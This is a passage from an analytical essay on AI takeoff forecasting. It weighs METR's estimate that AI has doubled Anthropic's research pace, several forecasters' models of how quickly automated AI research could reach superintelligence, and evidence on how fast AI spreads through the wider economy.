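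That reading is reasonable but not certain, partly because METR's comparison doesn't quite match the policy. METR's baseline runs until October 2025, when agents were already doing some of the research. Without their help, the baseline would be slower and the acceleration would look larger. But the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace, which could be higher than METR's average for the whole period. The central estimate of 1.7 also falls short if the full doubling has to come from AI.

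### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates this labour uplift at roughly tenfold. She reaches that estimate in three steps.

Cotra assumes that capability depends on effective compute, which grows through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms had instead contributed two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

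The next assumption is that experiment compute and labour matter about equally, and that each can partly replace the other. The pace of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of their product. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour (2² to 3²). If compute instead accounts for two-thirds of the research effort, the same speedup takes 8 to 27 times the labour (2³ to 3³).

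The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The human staff keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months would be about tenfold, though she thinks substantially more or less is plausible.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the last step is. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Their figures imply that research effort has to grow as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve at twice their old pace for six months, they end up 1.7 times further ahead than at the old pace. Research effort then has to be 1.7 times higher too, which takes three times the labour, on top of the fourfold increase needed to double the pace. The total uplift is therefore 4 × 3, or 12.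 If algorithms improve at three times their old pace, the total is 9 × 9, or 81, far more than anyone at Anthropic has reported. So if METR is right about the pace, either the speed-up in algorithms is near the bottom of Cotra's range, or finding new ideas is easier than past trends suggest, or something besides labour has helped.

A tenfold uplift is also a stronger claim than having ten times as many researchers, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra means researchers get through ten days of work each day, including the thinking, reading and meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines uplift similarly, calling it "serial labor acceleration". Its author thought even a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview was very unlikely.

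Other estimates vary widely. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, as METR's trial with programmers showed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's finding that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He made the big assumption that each line was as useful as before and tried several economic models, all of which gave an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

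Cotra's argument also works in reverse. If the true uplift were threefold, algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast (√3). With algorithms and training compute contributing equally, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, which happens to match METR's estimate for all developers. So anyone who doubts the tenfold figure should also doubt either that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace or that Cotra's formula describes the research.

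### What if the acceleration compounds?

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. As an illustration, suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The first two years' worth takes 12 months, the next two take six months, then three, and the whole series adds up to two years. The total is one year if each doubling takes only one year's worth of progress, and four years if it takes four years' worth.

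METR's data cover roughly one doubling, and other factors may have helped start it, so there is too little evidence to choose between these schedules. The later steps also soon become shorter than a training run, which could slow them down. Still, the calculation shows why a doubling should worry people who expected weak feedback. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

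### Is the feedback strong enough?

Six weeks before METR's assessment, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop was far too weak for an explosion. He accepted that AI was helping to improve AI and expected very rapid progress, but he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that impressive gains in AI's output bring sharply diminishing returns, and that steady progress had required exponentially more resources. He also saw no signs of runaway acceleration.

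METR's measurements weaken that last argument, because they include unreleased models and show a clear rise in pace. But they don't refute the estimate of the loop's strength, because Anthropic's computing power and staff kept growing throughout the year. Its pace of progress could therefore double even if AI couldn't sustain the acceleration without that growth.

Cunningham and colleagues' test makes it possible to compare Naam's estimate with Cotra's. In their test, a loop with a strength above 1 keeps accelerating by itself, so Naam's estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cotra's formula turns a tenfold labour uplift into about 3.2 times the total research effort (√10), because compute provides the other half. If that gain came over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the strength is:

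6.5 × ln(3.2) / 16 ≈ 0.5

That is more than twice Naam's estimate but only half of what an explosion would require. The true average may be lower, because Anthropic's newest models are more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain was spread over more points. But the loop could also be stronger now than its average. Given these numbers, someone could accept Cotra's tenfold uplift and still doubt that the acceleration will compound.

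### Better scores or better AI?

METR's estimate covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and it warns that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. More reinforcement learning on easily checked tasks could improve a model's benchmark scores more than its ability to choose experiments or interpret results.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast progress appears to be. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. But this emphasis on coding could make the index overstate progress in general.

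Many benchmarks in Anthropic's index are also close to saturation, so fewer tests can distinguish the best models. METR has had the same problem in its own testing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

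The baseline could also be misleading. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In that case, part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to a normal pace.

Even a real acceleration could be a one-off gain. If agents have mainly sped up coding and debugging, for example, further acceleration would require speeding up other parts of research, such as deciding what to test and running experiments. METR saw the internal data and did not find bottlenecks, which is evidence against a one-off gain, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

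### What the next year could show

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after, which matches METR's ratio of 1.9. The possible explanations for the faster rise then predict different results by October 2027.

| Explanation | First six months | Next six months | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary boost that has ended | 5 points | 5 points | 10 points |
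| A lasting increase in pace | 9.5 points | 9.5 points | 19 points |
| Compounding, with the pace rising 1.9-fold a year | 15 points | 21 points | 36 points |

A rise of 36 points would be strong evidence of compounding if training compute hadn't also started to grow faster. Six months of data would probably be too noisy, since even METR's interval for a full year runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, or 15 to 28 points in this example.

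Benchmark tuning could produce any of these rows, so evaluators would also need tests that developers hadn't trained for, including long projects without an automatic score. If Anthropic's index rose by 36 points while progress on those tests stayed at its old pace, the acceleration would mostly be an effect of tuning. Comparing companies would also help, because OpenAI's researchers rely heavily on agents too. If AI is the main cause, OpenAI's unreleased models should show a similar acceleration. They wouldn't necessarily show one if the cause was a change specific to Anthropic or a slow baseline.

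The middle row is the hardest to interpret, because AI's contribution may still be growing even when the pace is steady. In the earlier calculation, keeping algorithms at twice their old pace for another year would require the labour uplift to grow from 12 to more than 100. If the uplift stayed at 12, progress would slow down again. Evaluators would therefore have to track how much AI speeds up researchers as well as how fast the models improve. A steady 19 points with a rapidly growing uplift would mean that AI was running into steep diminishing returns, as Naam expects. The same 19 points with a constant uplift would mean that ideas weren't getting harder to find as quickly as past trends suggest, so further gains in uplift would be more likely to compound.

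## How long do forecasters and researchers expect the transition to take?

Most published forecasts of takeoff have a median between one and four years. But their starting points differ, and several forecasters give significant probability both to a takeoff of less than a year and to one of more than ten. No takeoff has happened before, so forecasters can't extrapolate from earlier cases. Instead, they model how AI research works, using measurements where they exist and guessing the rest.

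### Crossing a gap in compute

In 2023, Davidson estimated roughly a 15% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in less than a year, and a 60% chance that this would take less than five years. His model starts from the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, which he estimated partly by comparison with the human brain. Training AI that can do a smaller share of tasks takes less effective compute. As the share of tasks AI can do grows, it takes over more of the work in software and hardware research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

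At the twelvefold yearly growth used in earlier examples, crossing his 10,000-fold compute gap would take 3.7 years even if AI never sped up research. A 100-fold gap would take less than two years.

The AI Futures Project notes that Davidson's model originally put human-level AI in 2040. Compute has since grown and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. That is a large error in the arrival date, but it doesn't test his forecast of how long takeoff lasts.

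### AI 2027, one milestone at a time

AI 2027 is a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which one company automates its research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the numbers behind it in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing. For each later step toward superintelligence, they estimate how long the company's human researchers would need without AI help and how much AI would speed them up.

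| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

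The speed-up grows during each step. If it grows by the same percentage with every year's worth of human work, the calendar time is:

human-only years × (1/start − 1/end) / ln(end/start)

For the last step, this gives 95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln 8, or about 0.16 years, which matches the published two months. The three medians add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is a little over a year because any one step could take far longer than its median. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

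The 19 years in the second row come from a short calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes about ten years' worth of research to automate a median researcher and five more to match the best one, so total research grows 1.5-fold between the two. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best as the best is above the median, so the total has to grow by 1.5², from 15 years' worth to almost 34, which takes 19 more years of research. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60. Their range for that input was 1 to 25 years, so the 19-year figure is very uncertain.

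The speed-up estimates are also rough. For the superhuman coder, the forecasters listed ways in which abundant coding would help, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, and guessed a factor for each. Multiplying the factors gave 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they thought was too high, so they used surveys instead.

One of the survey-based estimates starts with a company whose people work 30 times as fast. Each person then has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would cut the gain to sevenfold. Having 30 times as many workers triples that, and making them all as good as the company's best multiplies it by 2.5. The forecasters then roughly halve the total because copies of one AI share blind spots, which leaves a 26-fold gain. An estimate based on another survey gave 24, so they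 settled on 25. Both estimates use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected slower progress. Four of them gave a median estimate of about seven months for the first step, and three gave a year for the second.

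### Coding, taste and the feedback loop

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, replaced this forecast. It lets the company's computing power keep growing and treats coding and research taste separately. The AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages.

The first stage ends with an automated coder, which can replace the company's coding staff. The model originally estimated when this would happen by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizon, with adjustments for AI's help with research and for slower growth in chips and staff. The required horizon is very uncertain. Kokotajlo thought in April 2026 that an AI would need to complete one-year tasks 80% of the time, while Lifland's figure was 125 years. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that switching Kokotajlo's model from one figure to the other delays the automated coder by only 14 months,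 because both expect horizons to grow very quickly towards the end of the stage.

In the second stage, AI catches up with the company's best researcher in research taste. This goes faster if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if AI already has good taste when the stage begins, and if its taste improves quickly. But in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding would speed up research by only about 15 times in the model, because a company that can code anything instantly still has to choose what to run on a limited number of chips.

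Better research taste gets around that limit by making each experiment more valuable. The third stage, after full automation, therefore depends mostly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In Lifland's median case, making software ten times as efficient gives AI about 1.8 times as much taste (10^0.248), but another tenfold gain requires about 2.1 times as much accumulated research (10^0.315). Taste improves slightly too slowly to keep up, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last.

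The ratio of those exponents, 0.248/0.315 or about 0.79, plays the same role as r, the returns to research effort. The AI 2027 forecast used values of 1.56 and 2.77 for r, with each doubling taking about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months in the AI 2027 forecast and 45 months in the new median case.

That comparison overstates the difference because it leaves out growth in computing power and further gains in coding, both of which speed up takeoff in the new model. The simulations also vary widely around the median. Research taste alone produces accelerating progress in 38% of them, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as steep as in AI 2027. Outcomes range from a takeoff that lasts a few months after full automation to one that stalls until the company gets more chips.

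### Why Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to artificial superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, which could matter a great deal within three years even if software progress alone fades. In the AXRP interview, he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

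His median for the time between the automated coder and AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is about 1.25 years, even though his median arrival dates for them, 2032 and 2035, are three years apart. Both dates have long tails, so the median time between them can differ from the gap between their medians.

Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff than Lifland, lasting one year under his median settings as of April 2026. Most of the difference comes from one setting, the rate at which AI moves up through the human range of research taste as it becomes more capable. Kokotajlo set it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's model lengthens takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years.

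By a rough calculation, the loop becomes strong enough to accelerate when this setting reaches about 2.7 (2.1 × 0.315/0.248), and the two men's values fall on opposite sides of that threshold. This assumes that taste improves in proportion to the setting and that everything else in Lifland's December median case stays the same.

Neither has good evidence for his number. Lifland based his on how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other domains. He told AXRP that essentially nobody, at least in public, had studied how research taste improves as AI becomes more generally capable.

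Kokotajlo also trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of arrival dates. In the simulations, takeoff tends to be faster when the automated coder arrives early, because some of the same settings speed up both. He isn't sure this is right, because a late takeoff could also be extremely fast. If AI research takes longer to automate, the world will have far more chips by then, and the first methods that work may be very inefficient, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

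### Three updates in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) mainly moved the expected start of takeoff earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also forecast a slightly faster takeoff than before.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project changed its takeoff model to simulate the training of the leading AI model. In the previous version, better software could take effect without a new training run. The change makes very fast takeoffs less likely, for the same reasons identified in Davidson's work on retraining.

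New evidence on research taste had the opposite effect. Early results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his setting from 2.1 to 2.3, and his colleague Brendan Halstead chose 2.69, almost exactly the rough threshold calculated above. I would be cautious about a test with checkable answers, because in Anthropic's own test Claude usually did worse than researchers who had chosen well.

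Halstead also adjusted his forecast by hand. In most simulations, he capped takeoff at ten, five or two years to allow for AI speeding up chip production. In a quarter of them, he also set a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that the model leaves out.

The group clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government halted training runs or a company paused to fix a safety problem, takeoff would take longer, but that wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong. In AI Futures Project's July scenario *AI 2040*, for example, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years.

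Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' later Q3.5 update also takes account of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### How much progress fits into a year?

In Forethought's 2025 estimate of how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be, Davidson and Tom Houlden ask how many years of AI progress at the recent pace would fit into one year, rather than using later milestones of ability. They start when AI has fully automated AI research and hold the stock of chips fixed. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in one year at about 60%, and of more than ten at about 20%.

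The result depends on how much full automation initially speeds up research, the value of r, and the distance to the limits of software. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden estimate r mainly from how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. They then raise the estimate to allow for AI also becoming more capable, and convert all the gains into an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit. It probably is, but efficiency has the advantage of having been measured for years.

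The takeoff time implied by Forethought's percentages depends on how far superintelligence is beyond full automation. If the gap is three years of ordinary progress, takeoff from full automation will probably take less than a year. If the gap is ten years, a takeoff that short is unlikely without more chips.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

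Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding, takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and eventually runs whole research cycles by itself. Almost all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automated research, but they disagreed about when it would happen and how fast it would be. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

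That split is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much work agents do, but they also have careers and often money invested in rapid progress. The sample also isn't representative, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and asked early participants to suggest others. The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

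METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a smaller pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated how likely rapid acceleration would be if AI achieved various hypothetical test results. Conditional questions like these separate disagreement about whether AI will pass a test from disagreement about how much research would speed up if it did.

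The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger forecasting panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters mostly predict similar progress, and that experts tend to predict more progress where the two groups differ.

### The forecasts side by side

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander also gives odds on how long AI will take to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields.

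| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI can do all of them | 15% under 1 year, 60% under 5 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence | Median about 1 year |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI research fully automated | One year later | 60% for over 3 years of progress, 20% for over 10 |
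| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Artificial superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |
| Kokotajlo's median settings, April 2026 | Automated coder | Artificial superintelligence | 1 year |
| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI beats top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4, 75% under 10 |

Forecasters measure takeoff between different milestones, which explains some of the spread in their estimates but not all of it. Alexander probably starts counting later than Lifland, since doing 90% of all knowledge work should be harder than replacing a company's programmers. A later start should make his takeoff shorter, but his median is twice as long as Lifland's.

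Much of the remaining disagreement is about how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. That depends mostly on research taste in the AI Futures Model, and on r, the returns to software R&D, in Forethought's model. A modest change in either can make the feedback loop accelerate instead of fade, so people with similar views of the evidence can make forecasts that differ by years.

The chance of a very long takeoff depends more on what happens when the software loop weakens. The AI 2027 forecast held training compute fixed, so a weak loop could leave AI stuck for decades, and its 80% interval stretched past 2100. In the newer model, computing power grows, so AI keeps improving in many of those cases. Halstead thinks including AI's help with chip production would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. The chance of a very short takeoff depends more on training runs and other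 delays, which is why the August update lowered it.

### How have the forecasts done so far?

Nobody can score the takeoff forecasts yet because an automated coder hasn't arrived, but predictions about the years before it are easier to check. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By August, it had raised its estimate to 70–90%. AI 2027 correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about coding automation, but incorrectly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by the middle of the year.

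This is a decent record for such a detailed scenario, though the people who wrote it also graded it. The record is also little evidence about takeoff speed, because steady progress up to an automated coder is compatible with both a one-year takeoff and a ten-year one.

The group has also made mistakes in modelling the feedback. Its original model for arrival dates assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast forever, which ignores that ideas get harder to find. Correcting this and lowering the estimated help from early AI moved the forecast date for the automated coder about two years later. The AI 2027 takeoff forecast mostly avoided the problem because it used estimates of how long people would need at each stage, after the easy ideas had already been found.

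Kokotajlo then erred in the other direction. In December 2025, he thought it more likely than not that benchmark progress would slow within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. A year later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Progress could still slow in 2027, within the period he gave.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

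The most urgent thing to check is coding uplift, the factor by which AI already speeds up software engineers. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project introduced a simple way to use it to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, so the gain has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. This fits what he told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July, when his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

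Cotra's November estimate of a tenfold labour uplift at Anthropic conflicts with Kokotajlo's much lower starting point. The estimate covers all research work, and the uplift for coding should be higher. Starting from 10, the gain has to rise only from 9 to 19, which would take about five months at Kokotajlo's rate and put the automated coder in the spring of 2027. Either Cotra's figure is much too high, or Kokotajlo's starting point was much too low and the period that most of these forecasts measure is about to begin.

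## Would fast progress inside AI companies change the wider world as fast?

AI could go far past human ability inside a few companies while most other workplaces change slowly. AI companies adopt their own models faster than anyone else can, because their staff get each model before the public does, know its faults and mostly don't need outside approval to use it for research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. At the start of that year, only 18% of American firms used AI in any part of their business, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

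A shortage of chips could widen the gap between progress inside AI companies and change in the wider world. Todd estimates that all the world's computing power could do the work of only about 100 million people with the abilities of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. A company whose agents are speeding up its research may prefer to use its chips for that research instead of renting them to customers.

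### Why adoption could take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however fast AI methods improve. Someone first has to turn a better method into a useful product. People then have to change how they work, and firms and laws often have to change too.

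Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Installing electric power didn't make factories much more efficient. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, that looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors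 had already found.

Testing in the real world takes time too. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of self-play to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with better cars collecting better data, but this took more than two decades because a car can't learn by crashing millions of times. AI may also have to learn separately in each workplace, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

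In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improving AI wouldn't remove these obstacles, because they lie outside the AI. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

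Their argument is convincing where a law or a slow experiment limits the pace of change, but weaker where the obstacle is fitting AI into a business. OpenAI currently sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to do this. If agents learned to do those engineers' jobs, adoption would speed up as AI improved.

### AI that firms could hire

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that AI able to do human cognitive work would spread more like skilled workers entering the economy than like cars or trains. A firm could give AI a job without redesigning its office, just as it can with a contractor. New firms staffed mostly by AI could also take customers from firms that were slow to change.

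This partly answers the point about unwritten knowledge, since new employees don't have it either. But they pick it up on the job. Without continual learning, AI might pass every test of professional skill and still be a poor replacement for someone who has worked at a firm for five years. Binder has tried to automate his own job and failed.

Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, because nobody knows whether AI of this kind will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That's reasonable for predicting when the economy will change. But a delay of a few years matters much more for takeoff, which most forecasters expect to last only one to four years. The economy might barely change until takeoff is over.

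Remote work is also only part of the economy. Suppose it makes up a third of all work, AI takes over all of it for free, and the people who used to do it move to other jobs. If the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, output rises by at most half. Spread over five years, that adds about 8% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but falls short of the doublings in Christiano's test. Better technology designed by AI and machines that do physical work could raise output further.

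### From chip design to power stations

Forethought describes slower feedback loops that run through the physical world. AI can help design better chips, help produce more of them, and eventually expand the industries that supply the chip factories. These loops could keep AI progress accelerating even if software alone can't. The table combines Ord's rough estimates for chips with Binder's for wider industry.

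| Loop | Typical delay | Why it takes that long |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to months | Some changes need a new training run |
| Chip design | Usually years | Factories have to make each new design before anyone can use it |
| Chip production | Years, or decades for a new generation of manufacturing technology | Companies have to build factories and very specialised machines |
| Wider industry | Several years for the first doubling of output, then one to two years | There are few robots to start with, and power stations take a lot of capital |

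AI already helps with chip design, as Chan and colleagues note, but faster design won't get a factory built any sooner unless AI improves construction too.

Binder calculates how fast the last loop could run, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it produced, physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years including construction delays. If it reinvested only half, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there aren't enough workers for all the extra factories. Robots would remove that limit and could be very profitable. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock.

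The wider world would take longer to change. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AI can do all human cognitive work, and another two years to double again. A two-year takeoff would therefore end before generation had doubled once.

He also thinks a few tasks only people can do would hardly matter. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. That works if most people can learn the task quickly, but less well if it takes years to learn, as surgery does.

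Binder's figures are a useful estimate of what machines could physically do. He assumes that technology stays as it was in 2017, which probably makes his estimate of growth too slow. His headline figure also assumes that nobody consumes the extra output, which makes the estimate too fast. Because he starts from AI that can do every cognitive job, his calculation can't show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about how long it takes to get permission, build trust and reorganise work.

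### What the economy shows so far

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether firms could hire AI the way they hire contractors. Agents attempt real freelance projects that clients paid people to do, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

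Narayanan and Kapoor argued that benchmarks are weak evidence of how well AI does real work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but exams mostly test knowledge, and a lawyer's most valuable work is much harder to score. That objection has less force against an index made of paid freelance projects, on which the best score rose 16-fold in 13 months. But these projects also need unusually little reorganisation, because the client has already written down what they want and agreed to let an outsider do it. Someone also still has to check the results to find the 41% that are good enough.

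Surveys give wildly different figures for how many people and firms use AI, mostly because they count different things. The 18% of firms in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* employ 32% of workers, since large firms are more likely to use AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a survey of senior managers in which 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI, and another survey in which about 41% of individuals use generative AI for work. By May 2026, 62% of Americans used it for work or in their personal lives, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

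These figures don't measure how much work people do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used AI. At the same rate, using AI for 20% of working hours would raise productivity by 5%. Many firms probably use it for far less than that, since around the start of 2026, 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT.

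This is also why people disagree about whether AI is spreading unusually fast. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting it faster than most technologies in history, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that two months is enough time to try a chatbot but not to reorganise work around it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Epoch AI is right about how fast people gained access and started experimenting, but hours of productive use matter more for the economy, and there is much less data on those.

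Revenue is better evidence than user counts because customers have to find AI worth paying for. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026. Todd doubts this pace can last, partly because there aren't enough chips to serve so many customers.

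Growth like this can't continue for long without becoming visible in the wider economy. If AI revenue starts at 0.1% of world output and grows 4.7-fold a year while the rest of the economy barely grows, it reaches about 2% after two years and 10% after three. Either revenue growth slows sharply within a few years or AI becomes one of the largest industries in the world.

The effect on jobs is still small. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employers cut 6,000 jobs overall (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies had blamed on AI, or about one for every 800 American workers, and estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the earlier trend (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Layoff counts leave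 out people whom firms never hire, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes signs that the effects fall most heavily on the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI.

The same report finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but early and mixed evidence for the whole economy. The economist Alex Imas had agreed that the gains weren't yet visible in national statistics. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he explains that he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. One revision is weak evidence, since productivity can rise for many reasons other than AI.

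So far, the economy looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor said it would. But Binder would also expect an ordinary economy at this stage, because even the best AI still fails most freelance projects. Their predictions will clearly differ only if AI succeeds at nearly all such projects.

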